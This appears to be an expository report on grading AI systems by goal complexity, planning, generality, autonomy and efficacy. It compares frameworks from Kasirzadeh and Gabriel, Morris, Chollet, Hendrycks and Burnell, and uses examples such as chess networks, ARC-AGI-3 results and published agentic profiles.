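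Simmler and Frischknecht wanted to help managers and lawyers judge how far people can trace and predict what a machine does. They grade autonomy separately from the human's role, so a self-driving car can be fully automated and still have little autonomy if its software always responds to the same information in the same way. A court may well need to know the car's autonomy grade after an accident, but that grade doesn't measure how well the car plans.

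### Goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closer to grading planning with their scale of *goal complexity*, which measures how many steps, subgoals and trade-offs a system can handle. They compare a complex goal to a maze, which gets harder as the way out gets longer and each junction offers more choices, and harder still if some actions have to happen in parallel. Constraints also add complexity, as do goals that change with the situation.

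To see how the grades differ, suppose a sales manager in London asks an AI assistant to get her to a meeting in Edinburgh.

| Grade | What the agent can do | The Edinburgh trip |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursues no goal | |
| GC.1 | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | Buys a ticket for the train she names |
| GC.2 | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Compares several sites to find the cheapest train that arrives before noon, then buys the ticket |
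| GC.3 | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Divides the trip into a train, a hotel and a taxi, and books each |
| GC.4 | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them difficult | Makes bookings that depend on one another and revises them when something changes |
| GC.5 | Does all of this, generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague objectives | |

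At GC.4 the assistant notices that the cheapest hotel is so far from the meeting that taxi fares would use up the saving. The client hasn't confirmed the date, so the assistant reserves a cancellable room before buying a non-refundable ticket. When the railway company cancels the train, the assistant moves the journey to the previous evening, adds a night at the hotel and checks that the trip still fits the budget.

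The main change at GC.3 is that the agent breaks its goal into subgoals, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe as a hierarchy. The broad goal of attending the meeting is at the top, subgoals such as finding somewhere to sleep are in the middle, and actions the agent can carry out directly, such as pressing a "book" button, are at the bottom. The agent keeps dividing tasks until only such actions are left.

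The grades measure more than one ability. GC.2 requires a longer or more intricate sequence of actions than GC.1, while GC.3 requires decomposing a goal into parts. AlphaGo is extremely good at finding sequences of actions but can't decompose a goal, so it is graded GC.2, one grade below ChatGPT-3.5. A higher grade therefore doesn't mean that a system can solve every problem a lower-graded one can.

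Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest plan length as a rough measure of goal complexity. One can count the steps in a task that a system completes, or measure the effort people typically need for it, which is also the basis of the time horizons used to measure recent agents. Counting steps can give a misleading picture of how much planning a task requires. Addressing 10,000 envelopes takes at least 10,000 steps but hardly any planning. Choosing the right interest rate for a national economy is one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples of a complex goal, yet the final action is to announce a single number. Human working time is a better measure for the interest rate because it includes the weeks of analysis beforehand, but it still gives the envelope task too high a score.

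The mathematical alternatives that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention have problems too. One is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. The rules of chess and the goal of checkmate fit on a few pages, but that length doesn't indicate how hard it is to beat a strong player. Another is computational complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel associate GC.1 with the class P, problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They associate both GC.3 and GC.4 with NP, problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The classes therefore can't separate GC.3 from GC.4.

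### Planning with and without a search tree

It isn't always clear whether a system is planning. Chess programs are the best-studied examples. Some choose strong moves by visibly searching through future positions, while others choose them without such a search.

Stockfish, a classical chess engine, uses a form of *minimax* search. It builds a game tree from its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. At some depth it stops and scores the positions it has reached. It then works backwards, taking the highest score when it is to move and the lowest when the opponent is, since the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the engine. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) means considering 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences.

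Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of positions a chess engine has to examine. If the engine has found that one move guarantees it an equal position, and then finds that the opponent can answer a second move by winning its queen for nothing, it can discard the second move without examining the other replies. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on the same approach, also search a tree, guided by a trained network. In all these programs, the planning is a separate process that a programmer can inspect.

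Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to approximate the judgements of a strong chess engine that does search. The network had 270 million parameters. It learned to estimate how good the available moves are in a given position, so it could choose one without searching a tree of possible replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast) games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

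*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports much higher ratings for programs that search, with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026. But those ratings come from a different list with different opponents, so the gap doesn't show how much search improves play.

Ruoss and colleagues' network arguably doesn't plan and only reproduces the results of its teacher's earlier planning. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes the method as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. But the network can't simply have memorised the answers, because Russell and Norvig estimated that a complete table of actions for a chess agent would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, a number with 155 digits. The network must have learned something that carries over to new positions, which could be a large stock of patterns, a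 way of looking ahead, or both.

Jenner and colleagues looked for look-ahead inside Leela's network, separately from the tree search that normally accompanies it (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). They chose puzzles with a single best line of play that are hard to judge without considering later moves. They used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run to see how the output changes. Interfering with the activity for the square where a later move in the line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move, as did blocking one connection that seemed to carry information about the later move.

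This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves, at least in such puzzles. Jenner and colleagues did not work out the exact algorithm, and they tested only whether the network looks ahead along one line of play, not whether it compares several lines, which one might call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and found some evidence that it considers alternative sequences. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position, so a single grade for its planning would average over very different cases.

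A network can look ahead to the right move and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets". It attributes the failures to learned priors (roughly, general tendencies to favour some moves over others) that override the look-ahead.

Newer networks also play well without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a later Leela network with 15 layers. BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100, using a single pass through the network for each move. It applies the same 15 layers to an obvious recapture and a difficult sacrifice, whereas an engine with a search tree can spend longer on the sacrifice.

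Jenner and colleagues warn that their results on chess don't justify immediate conclusions about language models. Some separate evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in 2025 that one of its language models chose rhyme words in advance, even though it produces text one word at a time. Before the model began the second line of a couplet, its internal activity already represented possible last words for that line. When the researchers suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line that ended in a different one.

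Language models can also plan by writing out their reasoning before they answer, which leaves a record that people can read, a little like a search tree. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* found no language model that, by April 2026, had reached competition level in chess by reasoning in words.

### Behaviour or mechanism?

A classification could grade a system's planning by what the system achieves or by how it chooses its actions. Sifakis favours the first approach, arguing that autonomy should be associated with functionality and not with specific techniques. The people affected by a system mostly care about what it does. A taxi passenger, for example, is equally safe whether the taxi braked because of a rule or a prediction. Grading by mechanism can also rank weaker systems above stronger ones. If only explicit search counted as planning, Ruoss and colleagues' chess network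 would rank below a student's program that searches two moves ahead, even though the network would win every game between them.

Russell and Norvig give a reason to examine how a system chooses its actions. They imagine an agent that looks up every action in a giant table. If the table were complete and correct, the agent would do exactly what its designer wanted, but they say it would have no autonomy, because the designer worked out every action in advance. If the environment changed unexpectedly, the agent would be lost. A test that covered only expected situations would not reveal this weakness.

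The same problem could arise with two chess programs that have equal ratings. Suppose the knight's move changes. A programmer can give the new rule to an engine that uses tree search, and the engine will then look ahead correctly, even if it misjudges some of the positions it reaches. A network that learned only the old game would probably need retraining. How a program chooses its moves may also matter for safety. Jenner and colleagues mention that a network might learn to optimise for something, which could pose new risks, and a chess rating wouldn't show whether this had happened.

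Behaviour still seems a better basis for a grade than mechanism. Researchers don't know the exact algorithm even in Leela's network, which they have studied closely, and the work on forgotten puzzles shows that a network can contain a planning mechanism without acting on it. Testers can, however, use what is known about the mechanism to choose which situations to try. To find out whether the travel assistant plans or follows a memorised sequence, a tester could cancel the train after the assistant has booked the hotel. If the assistant still books a taxi to meet the cancelled train, it shouldn't be graded GC.4, however well it handles an ordinary trip.

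## How is specialisation graded, and can generality be measured?

Grading an AI system's specialisation requires counting the kinds of task it can do. A travel assistant, for example, may plan trips very well and be unable to do anything else. The grader must decide where one kind of task ends and another begins, and how well the system must perform a task for it to count. Classification schemes differ on both decisions, and some leave them open.

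### Skill and breadth in one table

Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by six levels of performance and two degrees of generality. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI involved | Ordinary software, such as a calculator | People paid online to do small jobs |
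| 1 | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Emerging Narrow AI | Emerging AGI |
| 2 | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent Narrow AI | Competent AGI |
| 3 | At least the 90th percentile | Expert Narrow AI | Expert AGI |
| 4 | At least the 99th percentile | Exceptional Narrow AI | Exceptional AGI |
| 5 | Better than every human | Superhuman Narrow AI | Artificial superintelligence |

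Older papers call level 4 "Virtuoso", Morris and colleagues' original name for it. From level 2 upwards, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they compare a program that writes English with people who are literate and fluent in English.

A general system is graded at the level it meets or exceeds on most tasks. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, though it may be superhuman at a few. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots competent at short essays and simple coding, but rated them Emerging AGI overall because they were weaker at most other tasks.

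Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks belong on the list or what proportion of them a system must pass. Suppose the list has 200 tasks and a system matches the median skilled adult on 150. The system is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means at least 90%. They expect the right proportion to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also want testers to keep adding tasks, so that a tester could refute a claim of generality by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't.

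The comparison with skilled adults sets a higher standard than the word "competent" suggests. An experienced accountant is probably worse than the median lawyer at drafting a contract and worse than the median translator at translating Japanese. If the list covered enough occupations, no person would qualify as competent.

### Six grades of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard two degrees of generality as too few, and propose six grades.

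| Grade | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 Null value | Nothing in any domain |
| G.1 Single speciality | Masters one task, such as one game, but can't transfer its ability even to closely related domains |
| G.2 Task domain mastery | Masters a set of closely related tasks with a common structure and type of objective, such as board games |
| G.3 Multiple task domain mastery | Works successfully in domains that need different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones |
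| G.4 Majority task domain mastery | Works successfully in most domains of human cognitive work |
| G.5 Fully general | Does every human cognitive task in every domain |

Morris and colleagues would call systems at both G.1 and G.2 narrow, but the distinction is useful in practice. A hospital that buys a program for finding lung tumours in X-rays needs another to find broken bones, whereas a program that had mastered medical images in general could do both.

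The six grades use words such as "mastery" and "successfully" instead of percentiles, so two people could grade the same chat model differently because one of them expects better legal advice. The grades also depend on how finely one divides the work. Translation could count as one task, or each pair of languages could count as a separate task in each direction. By the second count, a program that translates among 20 languages would do 20 × 19 = 380 tasks but still be fairly specialised. This is presumably why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count domains instead of tasks at the higher grades, but there is no agreed list of domains either.

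### Breadth depends on the pass mark

Suppose testers score two systems from 0 to 1 on translation, chess and tax advice. The specialist scores 1.0 on translation and 0 on the other two, while the generalist scores 0.6 on all three. We can define breadth at a pass mark θ as the share of tasks on which a system scores at least θ.

| Pass mark | Specialist's breadth | Generalist's breadth |
|---|---|---|
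| 0.5 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| 0.7 | 1/3 | 0/3 |

Raising the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.7 reverses which system counts as broader, though neither system has changed. At 0.5 the generalist is three times as broad as the specialist, but at 0.7 it passes nothing.

Taking the average score, which is 0.33 for the specialist and 0.6 for the generalist, avoids the need to choose a pass mark. This average equals a system's breadth averaged over all pass marks from 0 to 1, so it gives a pass mark of 0.1 as much weight as one of 0.9. A company that needs a score of 0.7 before it will rely on tax advice would not use the generalist, despite its higher average.

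### Legg and Hutter: every possible environment

Any list of tasks reflects somebody's choices. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by including every environment that a computer could simulate. They describe intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

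Here π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action based on everything it has observed. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward lies between 0 and 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is therefore a weighted sum of its expected rewards across the environments in E.

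The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. As a result, an agent can outscore another that succeeds in more environments. Suppose three environments have shortest programs of 3, 5 and 6 bits, which gives them weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64. An agent that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.125, while an agent that earns the full reward in the other two and nothing in the simplest scores about 0.047.

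Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K(μ) requires knowing which of the shorter programs simulate the same environment, including programs that run for a very long time without producing anything. No general method can determine whether such a program will ever produce an output, because that would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that behaves optimally across computable environments, is a benchmark for theory rather than something one could build.

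Legg and Joel Veness estimated the measure in 2011 by generating random programs as environments and averaging the rewards that some simple learning agents earned in them. The scores still depend on the choice of programming language. A short program in one language may be long in another, and an extra 100 bits divides an environment's weight by 2¹⁰⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable agent, some choice of language gives it a score close to the maximum. The measure therefore requires choosing a language instead of a set of tasks, and this choice is less obvious but can matter just as much.

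### Chollet: learning new skills

François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. A simplified version of his formula for one task is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

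Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test goes beyond the material the system learned from. The full formula averages over many tasks and ways of teaching them, and accounts for the value of each skill. It uses a form of Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly.

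Suppose two systems learn to recognise edible mushrooms and both reach 90% accuracy. One needed 50 labelled pictures and the other 50,000. A comparison of skill would rank them equally, but Chollet would rank the first much higher, provided its developers hadn't built in knowledge of mushrooms.

Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A noughts-and-crosses program that stores the right move for every position doesn't generalise, because it never meets a situation its programmer didn't foresee. An image classifier that recognises a cat in a new photograph shows *local generalisation*, which means handling new examples of a familiar kind. A household robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would show *broad generalisation*, which means coping with unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks. People are capable of *extreme generalisation*, which means handling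 entirely new tasks that have only abstract similarities to earlier ones.

These degrees measure something different from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades. A system trained on a thousand unrelated tasks might reach G.3 while showing only local generalisation on each. Its breadth would come from its training data, and it could fail at a task it was not trained on.

### Hernández-Orallo: capability and generality apart

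José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separate how much a system can do from how consistently it does it, in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021). They assign each task a difficulty h, and let ψ(h) be the system's average success on tasks of that difficulty. The measures are then

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

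generality = 1 ÷ spread.

Capability is the area under the success curve. The spread is small if the system succeeds at nearly everything up to some difficulty and fails at nearly everything beyond it. Suppose one system does every task up to difficulty 5 and none above. Another does half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10, because it can do all the ones about numbers and none about words. Both have a capability of 5. The first has a spread of √(25 − 25) = 0, so its generality is unlimited. The second has a spread of √(50 − 25) = 5, so its generality is 0.2.

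Under this definition, a weak system can be very general, as long as it can do all the easy tasks, and a strong system can be a specialist. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that capability and generality did not always go together.

The result depends on how one measures difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for most people and trivial for a calculator, so a calculator would succeed at much higher difficulties on a scale based on human errors than on one based on computing time. The curve also doesn't show why a system fails. A system that succeeds at random on half its attempts at every task would have the same generality as the one that is good with numbers and hopeless with words.

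### Ten domains of human ability

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, from psychology, groups human abilities according to how people's results on many tests vary together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts ten domains from this theory and gives each 10% of an "AGI score". A score of 100% means a system matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
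|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain contains narrower abilities, each worth a share of the points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes planning a trip that satisfies several constraints and working out whether a shopper would know that a tin of crisps has gone mouldy. A tester might check long-term storage by introducing the system to somebody and asking for the person's name the next day. Neither model scored any points for this kind of memory, although GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics.

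Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but don't provide a fixed set of questions. Testers can use whatever evaluations are best at the time and grade the answers by hand. This makes it harder for a developer to raise the score by training on the test questions, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a real problem, but two careful testers can also arrive at different totals.

Here too, the result depends on the pass mark. GPT-5 passes eight of the ten domains if the pass mark is 40% of a domain's points, five if it is 50%, and three if it is 90%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes the scores for its frontier model from Hendrycks and colleagues' table.

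### Profiles against a human sample

Google DeepMind followed Morris and colleagues' levels with a plan to measure abilities one by one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the plan, lists ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

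Testers would first give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, keeping the questions private so that developers couldn't train on them. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result would be a cognitive profile with ten percentiles and no overall score.

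Burnell and colleagues propose a framework for measuring generality, but they present profiles only for hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties overlap with Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, but the differences affect what a system gets credit for. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point out of 100, whereas Burnell and colleagues make it a main part of executive functions, one of their faculties. The older scheme, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives up to ten points for speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately because it partly depends on hardware and network connections.

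### Games with no instructions

ARC Prize, an organisation that Chollet co-founded, develops tests based on his idea of skill acquisition. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 measured "passive fluid intelligence". In these tests, a system works out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses interactive games, all of which people can solve. Nobody explains the controls or the objective, so the system has to explore, work out how the game behaves, identify a goal and plan how to reach it.

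ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. At medium reasoning effort the gap was wider, with scores of 38.6% and 98.4%.

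In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these features, retaining reasoning and compacting conversations, tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI argued that agents do best when they remember what they have done. That is reasonable, since a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies under similar conditions, and the Provider Adapter score for predicting what a customer could achieve with Astra.

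Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model counts as more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, known as the harness. Astra's scores suggest that reports of a model's generality should name the harness.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This is impressive evidence of efficient learning, and it counters the objection that AI systems can succeed only at games they have practised. But ARC Prize reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn everything people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability with only one family of turn-based puzzle games. It also counts only the actions taken during a game, whereas Chollet's formula would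 include relevant experience from training. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't show how efficiently Astra could learn to negotiate a lease or recognise a bird by its song.

### Which tasks, and compared with whom?

The choice of tasks can decide the result. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory has included abilities such as smell and touch, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* points out that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory domains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory and gives sensorimotor ability half the weight:

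G = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score.

A language model with full marks for all cognitive abilities and none for sensorimotor ability would score 0.5 on this measure. On Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, a model with no body could score 100%. They say they exclude physical ability because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. Morris and colleagues likewise hold that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI. These decisions are reasonable for software but would be strange for comparing warehouse robots.

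A useful measure of generality has to favour some tasks over others. If it weighted every possible task equally, a clever agent would lose in some environments what it gained in others, because for each environment that rewards an action, one can describe another that punishes it. Morris and colleagues would favour tasks that people value, including for social or artistic reasons. This seems a better basis than choosing whichever tasks are easiest to mark automatically.

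Papers also differ in which people they compare AI systems with. Morris and colleagues use adults with the relevant skill, Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A program that reads Japanese about as well as a student in her third year of lessons would outperform nearly everyone in a representative British sample but fall well below the median of people who can read Japanese, so a percentile means little unless the comparison group is known.

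Some of what machines do has no human equivalent. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and language models, which take in text directly without seeing or hearing it. They therefore treat their list of faculties as a starting point to revise as systems develop. Comparing AI systems with humans also has a practical use, because most people who ask how general a system is want to know how much human work it could do.

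### Uneven abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues call the profiles of current models "jagged" because they combine great strengths with severe weaknesses. People's abilities are uneven too, but they tend to vary together, so a psychologist can learn something about a person's general ability from a few tests. The same inference is riskier with a model. GPT-5, for example, is strong in mathematics but can't remember yesterday's conversation, a combination nobody would expect in a person.

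Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies finding that many of AI systems' abilities improve together as training computation increases. This is some evidence of a common factor, but it concerns differences between models, and all the models compared could share the same gap in ability.

Adding up the scores hides such gaps. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% for speed and zero for long-term memory storage would still gain nine points from its speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly criticises the arithmetic mean because exceptional strength in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Changing the weights or the type of average would alter the total considerably. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. With a geometric mean,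 which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, it would score zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues already concede most of this. They describe their weights as one of many possible configurations, and warn that a system with a total score of 90% could still be badly impaired if it had no long-term storage. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. The profile works well for anyone choosing a system for a particular job, who can look at the abilities the job needs. It is less useful for ranking systems by generality, since one system may score higher than another on some abilities and lower on others.

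Broader rankings have the same problem. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Readers can't tell from that score which tasks the model still fails.

Developers often work around one of a model's weaknesses by using one of its strengths. A model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of earlier work, and one with unreliable recall can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, so an effective workaround should count in their scheme.

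The disagreement matters less if testers choose tasks on which a poor workaround would fail. Suppose an office assistant keeps notes because its model can't form lasting memories. Asking it for a client's name the next day may not reveal any weakness. A better test would have the assistant handle the client's affairs for two months, with corrections and changes of mind, and then check whether it still follows an instruction from the first week.

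## Where do perception systems, game players, cars and language models fall?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have graded four of the five example systems, all but the image classifier, for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They call a system's four grades its *agentic profile*. The last two sections described the grades for goal complexity (GC) and generality (G).

### Autonomy and efficacy

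Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They adapted their scale from the driving levels. The *principal* is whoever directs the system, usually a person or group but sometimes another AI system.

| Grade | What the system does by itself | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1 Restricted | One automated task | Directly oversees all the other tasks |
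| A.2 Partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Keeps oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
| A.5 Full | All tasks | Nothing |

"All tasks" has a fairly clear meaning for a car, because every car does the same job. It's much less clear for other AI systems, so a grader first has to decide which tasks belong to the system's job. Several of the disputed grades below depend on that decision.

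Efficacy is a system's ability to perceive and affect its environment. An AI financial adviser that only recommends trades has less efficacy than one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy by how much the system can change its environment and by the kind of environment.

The classification has four degrees of impact. A system may only observe, or it may have a constrained impact, with few available actions or only local and temporary effects. An intermediate impact means substantial and lasting changes, and a comprehensive one approaches full control. The environment can be simulated, mediated or physical. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people who act on its output.

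| Environment | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Among systems that do more than observe, each step down or to the right adds one grade. A motor that can only open and close a greenhouse window therefore gets E.3, the same grade as a program with full control of a simulated city. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the grades as rough guidance and accept that some uses may need different weightings.

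### The four published profiles

AlphaGo gets A.3 for autonomy. It evaluates positions and chooses moves without help, but people start and end its games, deal with technical faults and make sure it follows tournament rules. Its efficacy is E.1, because it can affect only the outcome of a game and can't change the rules. It gets GC.2 because it pursues a single goal, maximising its chance of winning, through a complex sequence of moves. It gets G.1 because it plays only Go.

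AlphaGo's E.1 grade is open to question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention *empowerment*, a measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it senses later, as one way to quantify impact. AlphaGo places half the stones on the board, so it has a lot of influence over the positions it will see, which could count as intermediate impact and earn it an E.2. Either grade would be low, which seems right for a system that can't affect anything outside a game.

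ChatGPT-3.5 gets A.2 for autonomy because it writes each reply by itself, but a person has to start the task and check the answer. Its efficacy is E.2 because its replies can influence what people think and do, but it can't act online or in the physical world. Its goal complexity is GC.3 because it responds sensibly to many complicated requests, but lacks the explicit reasoning needed to break the hardest ones into parts. Its generality is G.3 because it can translate, give advice and find information, among other things.

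Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is rated A.3 because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. It is rated GC.4 for its stronger reasoning and its ability to coordinate several objectives. Its G.3 rating is the same as ChatGPT-3.5's.

Its efficacy grade, E.3, is harder to derive from the matrix. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that it acts mainly in a mediated environment but can also affect the world more directly, such as by sending commands to other programs. If it pays a bill through a bank's website, the environment isn't mediated, because no person has to act on its output. The environment isn't physical either, because no object is moved, or simulated, because nobody can reset the bank account. E.3 is a reasonable compromise, but the matrix should have another column for digital systems with real consequences.

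The Waymo car gets A.4 because it chooses routes, avoids obstacles and responds to unexpected situations without a driver, though it may ask a remote human for help in unusual cases. It gets E.4 because it acts directly on the physical world, often irreversibly, and affects passengers and other road users. Its goal complexity is GC.4, since it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while following a route and obeying traffic law. It gets G.2 because driving involves several related tasks in one domain.

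### Does an image classifier belong on the scale?

We applied Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rubric to an image classifier ourselves, because they don't grade one. Suppose a hospital's program labels each X-ray "tumour" or "no tumour" as it arrives, and a doctor reads the label before deciding what to do.

The classifier fits A.1, since it does one task automatically and people oversee the rest of the patient's care. It also fits G.1. For efficacy, E.2 is more consistent than E.0, the grade for a system that only observes. ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 because people act on what it writes, and a doctor may act on the classifier's label just as readily.

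GC.0 seems right for goal complexity. The developers had a goal when they trained the program, but the finished program only computes a label from a picture. It doesn't choose the label for its effects, and it does nothing further if the doctor ignores it. Even a thermostat does more, because it keeps the heater on until the room reaches the set temperature.

The GC.0 grade is a reason to doubt the other three. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, something isn't an agent if it pursues no goal or can't influence its environment. Yet the lowest degree of impact in their scheme describes an "AI agent" that can only observe. If only agents should have agentic profiles, neither a pure observer nor a classifier without a goal should have one.

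An autonomy grade of zero would also be misleading. A system at A.0 can act only as its principal dictates, but nobody dictates the classifier's labels, and it would be useless if someone did. "Not applicable" describes its autonomy better than "none", at least while a doctor makes every decision that follows from a label.

A perception system can become an agent by controlling what it perceives. Lassiter and Bent describe two kinds of task in which a system answers questions in words about what it sees. In visual question answering, the system has a fixed view. In embodied question answering, it has to choose actions that help it find the answer, such as travelling through a house to learn which room contains the blue couch.

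The other way is for somebody to connect the system's output to an action. Morris and colleagues list toxicity detectors, which judge whether text is abusive, as Competent Narrow AI. One website might show the detector's scores to a moderator, while another automatically deletes every comment that scores above 0.9. The second site's system acts without approval, possibly thousands of times a day. The detector is equally skilled and specialised on both sites, so its place in Morris and colleagues' table doesn't change. An autonomy grade is useful only for the whole system on the second site.

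### A current agent

The published profiles date from 2025 and describe systems that were already ageing. For a current example, we apply the same rubric to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for editing files and running commands, and again assign the grades ourselves.

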